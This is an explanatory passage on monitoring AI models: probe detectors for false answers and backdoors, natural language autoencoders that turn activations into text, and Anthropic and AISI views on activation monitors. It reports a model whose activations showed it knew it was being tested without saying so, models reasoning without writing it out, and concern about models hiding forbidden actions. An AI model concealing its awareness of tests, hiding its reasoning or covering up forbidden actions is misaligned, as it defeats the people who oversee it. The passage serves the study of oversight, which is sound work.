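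The claim of 95% also covers false answers, backdoors and toxic text. For false answers, no single detector scored above 0.7, hardly better than flagging everything. Combining all the features raised the score to between 0.956 and 0.987. Part of that improvement is puzzling, because two detectors that scored 0.526 and 0.476 separately on Llama 2 reached 0.995 together, while the same pair reached only 0.753 on Llama 3.1. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

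### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what its makers trained it to detect. Anthropic has developed a more open-ended tool, the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the language model under study. One copy, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a written description. The other, $R$, tries to recover the activation from the description alone:

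$$\hat h = R(V(h)).$$

Training adjusts both copies to bring $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. If the description leaves out something important, $R$ can't restore it, so $V$ learns to include it.

This training doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle settle on a private code. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and grew more informative during training, and they checked important findings by other methods. They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although the model never mentioned this in its output.

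*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving practical. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

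One reason to use them anyway is that reading a model's output is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The team's main concern is misbehaviour that begins with the model, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions, so its experience is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

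The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shares Anthropic's caution. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. For now, providers have good reason to combine activation monitors with refusal training and filters on prompts and answers, even if a monitor has done well against old attacks.
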